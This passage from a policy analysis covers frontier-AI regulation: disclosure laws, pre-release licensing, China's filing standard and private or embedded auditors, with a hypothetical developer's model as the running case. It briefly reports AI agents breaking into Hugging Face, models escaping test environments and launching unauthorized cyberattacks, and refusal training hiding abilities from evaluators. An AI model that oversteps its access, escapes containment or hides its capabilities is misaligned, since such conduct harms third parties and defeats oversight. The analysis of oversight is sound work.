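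### Narrower laws in California, New York and South Korea

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its strictest rules to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. They may redact trade secrets from both. They must also send confidential material to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including reports of critical safety incidents, normally due within 15 days, and regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

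New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in early 2026 made it similar to SB 53, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate violations and order a company to correct them, but it has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

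| | What the public gets | What officials get | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documentation, incident reports and, on demand, further information and access to the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Risk framework and a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
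| New York RAISE Act | Risk framework and reports on new models | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Notices and labels telling users about AI | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

None of these three laws requires a developer to give officials detailed composition data, though a separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a general description of their training datasets. The three laws also don't give officials access to weights comparable to the EU's. A Californian official who doubts Larkfield's account of L5 can ask the attorney general to sue over a false statement, but has no power under SB 53 to rerun the test.

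The penalties differ even more. A fine of $1 million is less than an hour's sales for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and the Korean maximum is much smaller. A large developer that obeys these laws probably does so mainly to protect its reputation, or because it already writes similar documents for the EU. But the American laws are short and clear about which documents are due and when, so a missing one is easy to spot.

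### Paperwork, and models that stay inside the company

Christoph raises the possibility that EU disclosure laws may produce documents that satisfy lawyers but don't show whether a model is safe. This is a fair criticism of the public training summary as a safety measure, since even an honest and complete summary would reveal little about dangerous knowledge. It applies less to the model reports, because the company has to answer for what is in them. If Larkfield reports that L5 failed a set of virology questions, the AI Office can demand access and test L5 on the same questions. If Larkfield claims that its filter removed the virology papers, it risks a fine if the logs show otherwise.

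But the AI Office needs staff to check what companies disclose, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told AFP that it had nowhere near enough. Companies can also guess how often an office with few testers will check their documents. The Commission plans to give signatories of the code more trust and send other companies more requests, which would help it use its staff sparingly. But it would then scrutinize Meta, which has not signed, more closely than signatories with equally powerful models. That weakens the claim that compulsory rules treat every company alike, although the underlying duties are the same.

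A more serious difficulty is that a developer may use its strongest model internally for months before selling it, or never sell it at all. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament argue that the rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" and so leave Europeans unprotected. The Act partly supports their reading. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A recital, which guides the Act's interpretation, also leaves out models that a company uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

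The Commission rejects the criticism. Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law against a developer "starting from the testing phase" if the developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. His examples included cyberattacks and biological or chemical misuse. Virkkunen has said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That view fits developers' duties to notify the Commission of an advanced model still in development and to deal with a model's risks before it goes on sale.

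Regnier's answer is strongest for a model that the company intends to sell and that has already caused harm outside the company. It is much weaker for a model that Larkfield keeps for its own researchers and that has not caused an accident. Larkfield could call its use of such a model a purely internal process. The Commission might reply that a model that writes the code for Larkfield's next commercial product is essential to that product. Both readings seem arguable, and no court has yet ruled on which is correct.

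California's lawmakers dealt with the problem more directly by requiring companies to summarize the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries could alert officials before an accident, whereas the Commission's argument depends on a loss of control having already happened. But each company writes its own summary, and the officials who receive it cannot demand the model.

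## Permission before release

Even a regulator with full information about a model may get it too late to prevent harm. Suppose Larkfield publishes L5's weights for anyone to download, and a week later officials discover that L5 can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. They can fine Larkfield and order it to take the files down, but they cannot delete the copies on other people's computers. If Larkfield instead sells access through its own servers, it can still switch L5 off, though it cannot take back instructions L5 has already given. The case for requiring permission before release is therefore strongest with open-weight models and with abilities that could do great harm within days. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a largely Chinese group of experts, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment where the harm would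 be widespread and hard to reverse.

Requiring approval before release also gives the developer a reason to produce evidence. Under a disclosure law, Larkfield can sell L5 while nobody knows how much virology got past its filter, so it has little reason to find out. If it needs approval, every week that question stays open costs it sales, and it will want to hand over the filter logs. The EU's AI Office can also keep a model off the market, but it has to find grounds for doing so first. Larkfield would prefer to hand over only the evidence that helps its case, so the reviewers still need to run their own tests, and those tests have to be reliable enough to justify a refusal.

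### Proposals for a licence

Some people in the industry once asked for licensing. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, cites Senate testimony supporting licensing by OpenAI's Sam Altman and by Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, then proposed a framework that would require developers to have a licence. To get one, they would have to manage risks, test models before deployment, control their data and report incidents.

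Anderljung and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, were more cautious. They thought licensing made sense only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate, and that it could overburden developers of models at the time. They also distinguished a licence to deploy a model from a licence to develop one. Licences in other dangerous industries mostly cover deployment, but thieves can steal a model before deployment, so they suggested that a development licence might be a useful addition. Frontier models have since carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, so their condition for licensing looks closer to being met, at least for cyber abilities.

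Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed introducing government approval in stages. Developers would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval to start. At the "release gate", regulators would review independent test results and either authorize the model or require more tests, better safeguards or further training. A company that refused to take part could lose access to the advanced chips it needs.

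Hawley and Blumenthal's current U.S. Senate bill would require less than their earlier framework. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program of standardized and classified tests, including attempts by expert attackers to defeat a model's safeguards. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the model. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

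The bill makes release conditional on a developer's cooperation with testing, not on the results. If Larkfield supplied everything the department asked for and L5 then failed the pathogen test, the department would send Larkfield a report on the risks, and Larkfield could release L5 anyway. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't make clear whether a developer must wait for the results. The minimum fine is modest, since ignoring the program for six weeks would cost at least $42 million, less than two days' revenue for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

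Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding, and predicts that this "de facto regulatory scheme" would turn into active regulation. The bill leaves room for that, since it would require the department to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements.

The bill has hardly moved. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no later action. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on that committee, became a co-sponsor in March 2026 (Chemical Facility Security News, *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938*, 2026). In September, the two sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). No vote appears to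 have followed by early December, and the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

Other senators were discussing a stronger rule that month. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that negotiators, including the majority leader, John Thune, were debating whether the government should be able to block the release of models it considers unsafe. Companies would be able to challenge the decision in federal court. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, by Lau and colleagues' count, but most bills need 60 votes, and in December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas a final law might contain.

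### China's filing regime

China already requires permission before release for public AI services that could sway opinion or mobilise people, a category that includes most general chatbots. The company files with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. That office reviews the company's own security assessment and puts questions to the model, and the CAC in Beijing makes the final decision.

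*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, contains the detailed criteria. It has been in force since 1 November 2025, and it supports the filing process and is also a reference for officials and outside evaluators. The checks on training data start with the source, which can be a web domain, a data supplier or an open dataset. The company takes a random sample before collecting anything. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not collect from that source. It samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters all the data before training. An assessor can check the results.

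| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions marked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
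| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids politics altogether, because the questions a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The company must also update its questions at least once a month.

According to Digital Policy Alert, a companion standard on training data has companies label every sample with details such as its web address or dataset name. A company that did this could work out fairly precisely what share of its data came from each source, information that Western evaluators rarely get. The main standard calls only for several sources of each kind and a "reasonable" balance of domestic and foreign data, not for those shares.

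#### What the tests would miss

All 31 risks in the main standard concern content. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, promoting terrorism or spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. Companies must also look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change how a model behaves) and audit their code. But the standard contains no test of whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen or break into a computer network, and no attempt to draw out abilities that refusal training has hidden.

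The sampling wouldn't find such dangers either. Checking 4,000 items by hand measures the overall share of bad material to within about 0.6 percentage points, which is precise enough for a 96% pass mark. But if one item in a million in L5's training data described a dangerous laboratory method, the chance of finding even one in a sample of 4,000 would be about 0.4%. Software that scanned a tenth of the data would scan many such items, but it would check only for the 31 listed risks, and the data could pass with 2% of it unacceptable.

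China shows that a state can require approval before AI models are released, but not that it can run such a system to screen for dangerous capabilities. The requirement doesn't seem to have crippled the industry, since the Chinese models in AISI's cyber study were only four to seven months behind the most advanced closed models. A review that took weeks of expert work might slow developers down much more than the current test of a few thousand questions. It is also unclear how strictly officials apply the rules. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, comes with a warning that the stricter measures may be hard to enforce because Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

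China has technical bodies that could run harder tests. Those that helped draft the standard include the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the national computer emergency response team (CNCERT/CC), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, and Zhongguancun Laboratory in Beijing. The list of drafters doesn't show which of them examine models for the CAC. It also includes Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so some of the companies that have to pass the test helped write it.

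### How many teams a gate would need

Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 30 frontier models a year and each review takes one team six weeks. The reviews would take 180 team-weeks a year. If each team works 46 weeks a year, the reviewing body needs about four teams. Thirty reviews a year is twice AISI's reported pace, though AISI may not have spent six weeks on each model.

Four teams would be enough only if models arrived at even intervals. They would be busy 98% of the time, so any cluster of releases would create a queue that they could rarely clear. If releases came at random, the average wait would eventually exceed half a year, according to standard queueing formulas. A fifth team would cut it to about a week and a half, and a sixth to a few days. Real queues would probably be longer because developers often time releases to answer a rival's, and models that fail and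 return for another evaluation would add to them.

Belfield expected a smaller load, because only a few companies can afford frontier training runs and each makes only one or two a year. But companies now release several versions from one run, and a reviewer has to decide which count as new models. If Larkfield gives L5 better tools and some extra training in biology, the result may be more dangerous than L5, even though the extra training took very little computing power.

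Regulators could reduce the work by requiring full approval only for models that cross a capability threshold, such as giving an amateur real help with a pathogen. They have mostly used computing power as the trigger instead because, as Belfield notes, people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. Regulators could combine the two by giving every model above a computing threshold a one-week screening and sending only those that showed a dangerous ability to the six-week review. If six of the 30 models went on to the full review, the total would fall from 180 team-weeks to 66, which two teams could manage. But a careless screening could miss a dangerous model. L5 scored badly on virology until the evaluators got a version without its refusal training, so a quick test of the finished product would have let it through.

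### What six weeks would cost a developer

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in 2026 that the leading model has typically stayed in the lead for about seven weeks. If L5 were the best model in the world and only Larkfield had to wait six weeks before release, Larkfield would have about one week to sell L5 before a rival overtook it. It would therefore have good reason to fight such a rule, and would do so.

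If every developer has to wait six weeks, however, the order of developers hardly changes. Each new leading model comes out six weeks later than it would have, and still leads for about seven weeks. Customers, including hospitals and the security teams who would have used the model to find flaws in their own software, lose six weeks' use of each one. Developers lose ground mainly to rivals the rule doesn't cover. If the makers of the open models in AISI's study faced no review, a six-week wait would cut the closed models' lead over those open models in cyber abilities by between a fifth and a third.

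Reviewers can shorten the wait by starting early. Belfield proposes independent evaluations throughout training. If a team spent four of its six weeks on L5's checkpoints and training data before Larkfield finished the model, the review would hold up the release by only two weeks. Starting early wouldn't save any team-weeks and might add some, because later training can bring out abilities that a checkpoint lacks, so the team would have to repeat its most important tests at the end. Larkfield would also have to show outsiders an unfinished model and a good deal of confidential training information.

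Requiring approval could also favour large companies over small ones, because a review costs a start-up a larger share of its budget. A high computing threshold mostly avoids this problem, since a company that can pay for a frontier training run can pay for a review. But S. 2938 would also cover anyone who "substantially modifies" a model above the threshold, so a firm of ten people that retrained a large open-weight model could have to join the federal program. Exempting small modifications would help that firm, but a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

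Large companies may also shape the test itself, as some did in China. Hawley, once a sponsor of licensing, now objects to AI executives' proposals partly because the proposals would let the companies help write the rules. At a hearing on 30 September, he argued for making companies liable for damage instead, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Liability would not require companies to wait in a queue or pass a test before release. It would do less about a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and liability would come too late for the victims.

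### Political use of the gate

A government that can withhold approval can use that power for purposes other than safety. China does so openly, because political content is part of the test. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the forerunner of today's standard, includes guidance on questions about China's political system and history. CSET, which translated the document, described this guidance as specific to the country's tightly censored internet.

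An elected government could misuse its power over releases more quietly. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers, or its owner, could let the tests drag on. The White House's treatment of CAISSI in 2026 makes that easier to imagine. Vague criteria, like some in S. 2938, would help such an official. The bill's program would collect data on the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include a significant erosion of "economic competition, and healthy labor markets". Almost any very capable model might threaten some jobs. The bill gives the department no power to refuse a model on those grounds, but a later licensing law could borrow the definition.

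Supporters of gating can respond with a narrow law that would list a few dangers, require written reasons for a refusal and let the developer appeal, as the Senate negotiators discussed. Appeals would give limited protection, since a model that leads for seven weeks may be out of date before a judge rules. A deadline would protect developers better. For example, Larkfield could release L5 if the agency had not refused it within six weeks. But an agency with too few teams would run out of time and let dangerous models through, so a deadline makes sense only if the government also pays for enough reviewers.

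### Models already in use inside the company

China's filing requirement applies to services for the public, and S. 2938 would forbid only "deployment", which it defines as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. Neither would stop Larkfield from using L5 for its own research for a year. Requiring permission before release would probably not have prevented the escapes from test environments in the summer of 2026 either.

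S. 2938's duty to take part and hand over information would go a little further than its ban, because it would also apply to a developer that had taken steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could therefore ask for L5's weights while Larkfield was still using the model only internally, though Larkfield might argue that a model it never meant to sell was not "for use in interstate or foreign commerce".

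Requiring permission before training starts would deal with internal use more directly. Belfield compares this to the permission that scientists need for some high-risk biological experiments. The developer would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, along with its security measures and testing plans. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so officials would have to rely on forecasts. They would either block harmless runs or approve nearly everything and depend on later tests.

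The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Safe models would not have to wait for routine approval. But the secretary would have to know about the danger and justify the order, so Larkfield would lose much of its reason to volunteer evidence. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public from it.

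A less drastic option is to add a second gate between training and internal use, for models that cross a capability threshold. This gate would catch L5 before Larkfield's researchers depended on it. But if all 30 models needed a full review at both gates, the work would double to 360 team-weeks and require about eight teams, unless the evaluators could reuse most of the first review in the second.

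## Private auditors, required by law or invited by the company

Reviewing every frontier model before release would take several teams of experts, and most governments don't have even one. Private organisations could do much of this work, either because the law requires developers to hire them or because developers invite them in. Supporters of both approaches assume that private groups can recruit scientists and build tools faster than public agencies.

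METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, secured funding commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, roughly seven times what CAISSI gets in a year. But experts are scarce in the private sector too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely.

### Regulators that compete for customers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market in private regulation in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their proposal, the government decides what outcomes it wants, for example that no chatbot gives an amateur real help with a pathogen. It then licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, and requires every developer to buy the services of one of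 them. Each regulator writes rules for its customers, checks that they comply and penalises those that don't. The government supervises the regulators to make sure they achieve those outcomes.

The regulators compete on things like cost and convenience, but not on how well they protect the public. Larkfield could choose a regulator with software that scans training data overnight over one that sends long questionnaires, as long as both met the government's standard. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will produce better methods of regulation, including some that use AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that AI agents will let small teams do far more work, and argues that competition among private bodies is a good way to discover how to govern with these agents.

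Hadfield and Clark don't expect regulatory markets to work in all circumstances, and catastrophic risk may be one of the harder cases. The government has to be able to tell strict regulators from lax ones, and it can't do this from results when the harm is rare. Suppose the customers of a strict regulator have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and those of a lax regulator have a 3% chance. After five years, the strict regulator has a 95% chance of a clean record and the lax one has an 86% chance. The lax regulator probably also has more customers, since it requires less of them. The government would have to check the regulators' work directly, perhaps by giving each of them a model with a known flaw to see who finds it. To do this, it would need some of the experts it had hoped to avoid hiring by relying on private regulators.

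### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose private auditors with a narrower job. The auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice, but they would not write the rules. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how its managers make decisions about safety.

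The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how thorough an audit is. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. At this level, Larkfield's auditors might test L5 and read the company's description of its training-data filter. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine more of the company. They might read the filter's logs, interview the engineers who built it and find out who approved the launch. At AAL-3 auditors take still less for granted, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any significant deception by the company.

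Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Auditors need more access at higher levels, which can include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company used its computing power, and staff interviews. Because a finding may be out of date within days or weeks, they propose combining periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with continuous automated monitoring and extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident.

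The paper describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, and calls for research and early trials. AAL-4 is so hard because even an accurate log of L5's filter would not rule out a second, unfiltered dataset at Larkfield. To rule that out, auditors would need to know what Larkfield's computers had been doing for months and make sense of an enormous amount of material.

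Even invited investigators have struggled with the volume of material. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two employees of the nonprofit METR and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at another nonprofit, spent six days in total at OpenAI investigating, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Greenblatt wrote that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A company that wanted to mislead the investigators could have made their work much harder.

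Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards, and it could revoke the accreditation of bad auditors. Governments could create demand for audits by requiring them of any company that sells AI to hospitals or the military.

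Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess frontier models and would probably get more business from the system it proposes. That is a reason to look closely at the proposal's safeguards, though few people outside these organisations know enough about auditing frontier models to write such a proposal.

### Illinois requires audits and California designates auditors

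Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses the internal controls meant to keep it compliant. The law also sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, for screening out conflicts of interest and for publishing the reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

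Much of the rest resembles the laws in California and New York. Developers' published risk frameworks must also cover their internal use of models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). An auditor could therefore examine whether Larkfield had kept its promises about L5 while L5 was still used only internally. The EU's AI Office might not have clear authority to do that.

A compliance audit can detect broken promises more easily than weak ones. If Larkfield promises to filter out virology papers but sets no limit on how many may get through, it can pass with a poor filter. The audits are also so infrequent that, at the recent pace, about seven models could take the lead and be overtaken between one audit and the next.

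Illinois legislators amended the law's provisions on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $3 million per violation.

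California has started instead with rules for the auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, and SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can verify that an AI model complies with state law. SB 813 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the version that a California State Assembly committee analysed in July, a state agency would designate auditors with proven expertise as "independent verification organizations", which could check a model against state law or an "advanced safety standard". The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source, and one of Brundage's co-authors works at Fathom.

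Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor. Neither Californian law appears to require this of frontier developers, though California helps buyers find a trustworthy auditor. Together the two states have some parts of Hadfield and Clark's market, but the auditors cannot write or enforce their own rules.

### The case for inviting evaluators in

Many people in the industry would rather invite evaluators than wait for a law. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in AI. As a first step, he proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Thirty-three days later, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work there. The first audits required in Illinois are still more than a year away.

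The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in also worked quickly, publishing their findings in August, the month after the incident. The EU's AI Office was only then sending out its first, fairly general requests for information.

An embedded evaluator may also learn things that an auditor with a list of documents wouldn't think to ask about. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague. At Larkfield, an engineer might mention over lunch that the filter had missed a lot of virology, and the evaluators could look at the logs that afternoon.

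Finally, confidential information can stay with the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, including training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see this material and publish their conclusions. Giving outsiders access carries security risks, but the METR team works in Anthropic's offices and on Anthropic's hardware. This is a good argument for evaluation on company premises, but not for invitation over law, since a legally required auditor could work there too.

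The White House has backed the voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord did not specify who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get or whom they would report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). A company could probably meet its pledge by giving a friendly evaluator a few weeks to answer a narrow question.

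### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic has given six METR employees roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Clubic reports that Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but that it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it.

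Only METR has this access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier study a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier will get more information and can publish without approval, except for redactions.

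OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Depending on the task, the assessors can see unfinished models, source code, and training and evaluation data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That could be more training information than the EU's AI Office receives by default.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Length or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
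| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall well short of the "employee-level access" Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI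 replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance. The terms do fall short of Altman's promise, but OpenAI has still agreed to more than any American law required of it, and within about two months.

### Lessons from accountants and rating agencies

Other industries have decades of experience with auditors who depend on the companies they check. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year, after it emerged that the accounts Andersen had approved concealed large debts.

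Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest. Investors used to pay for ratings, but since the 1970s bond issuers have mostly paid, and an issuer that expects a bad rating from one agency can try another. The US government's inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 eventually lost that rating. The agencies also misjudged house prices, as many people without this conflict did, so the conflict alone can't explain all of those downgrades.

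#### Who pays

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, a consulting company, looks much like Andersen's with Enron. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly for the work, and the two have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic itself says an evaluator should not hold equity in the company, and Clubic reports that Anthropic also wants evaluators to be financially and operationally independent of it. Accenture, as a business partner, seems unlikely to meet that standard.

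OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors regardless of their results, and some decline, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Possible acquisitions raise a different problem, because an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned OpenAI down, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi.

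A nonprofit auditor funded by donors doesn't need fees from developers, but it still needs access from them. METR's early work depended on the goodwill of companies, which gave it non-public access and free computing credits, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. If a developer denied METR access after a harsh report, METR would have less to offer its donors, so the developer has some influence over METR even without paying it.

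Requiring audits by law doesn't remove this problem. Larkfield would hire its own auditor in Illinois and presumably pay for it, as Enron did.

#### Who chooses the auditor and the question

The developer chooses the auditor under both approaches. In Illinois, it must choose one that meets the state's rules, and it cannot decide what the auditor examines. Every auditor there will have to check whether the developer has met its obligations. An invited evaluator often has to negotiate what it will examine. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than the study METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out.

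#### Who may publish

Publication rights have improved quickly. In November 2025, OpenAI required assessors to get its written approval before publishing. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October, according to unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

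Ten days later Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings. It can still require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. That seems a good compromise, because readers will at least know when something important is missing.

OpenAI's terms are less generous. The company can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

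*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay can be justified if a criminal could exploit the flaw. But OpenAI also has legal reasons for caution, because California's attorney general sued it in November over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents, and a published finding could help the state's case.

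Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputes that. Whoever is right, its remaining staff may now be less willing to tell evaluators informally about problems such as a faulty filter.

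#### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the government, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. No US federal law would stop Anthropic from declining to renew METR's access, or OpenAI from letting its short agreements run out, though the companies would face some embarrassment. In Illinois, Larkfield could probably change its auditor, but from 2028 it could not go without one, and frequent changes would be easy to notice in the published reports.

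### How to make auditors more independent

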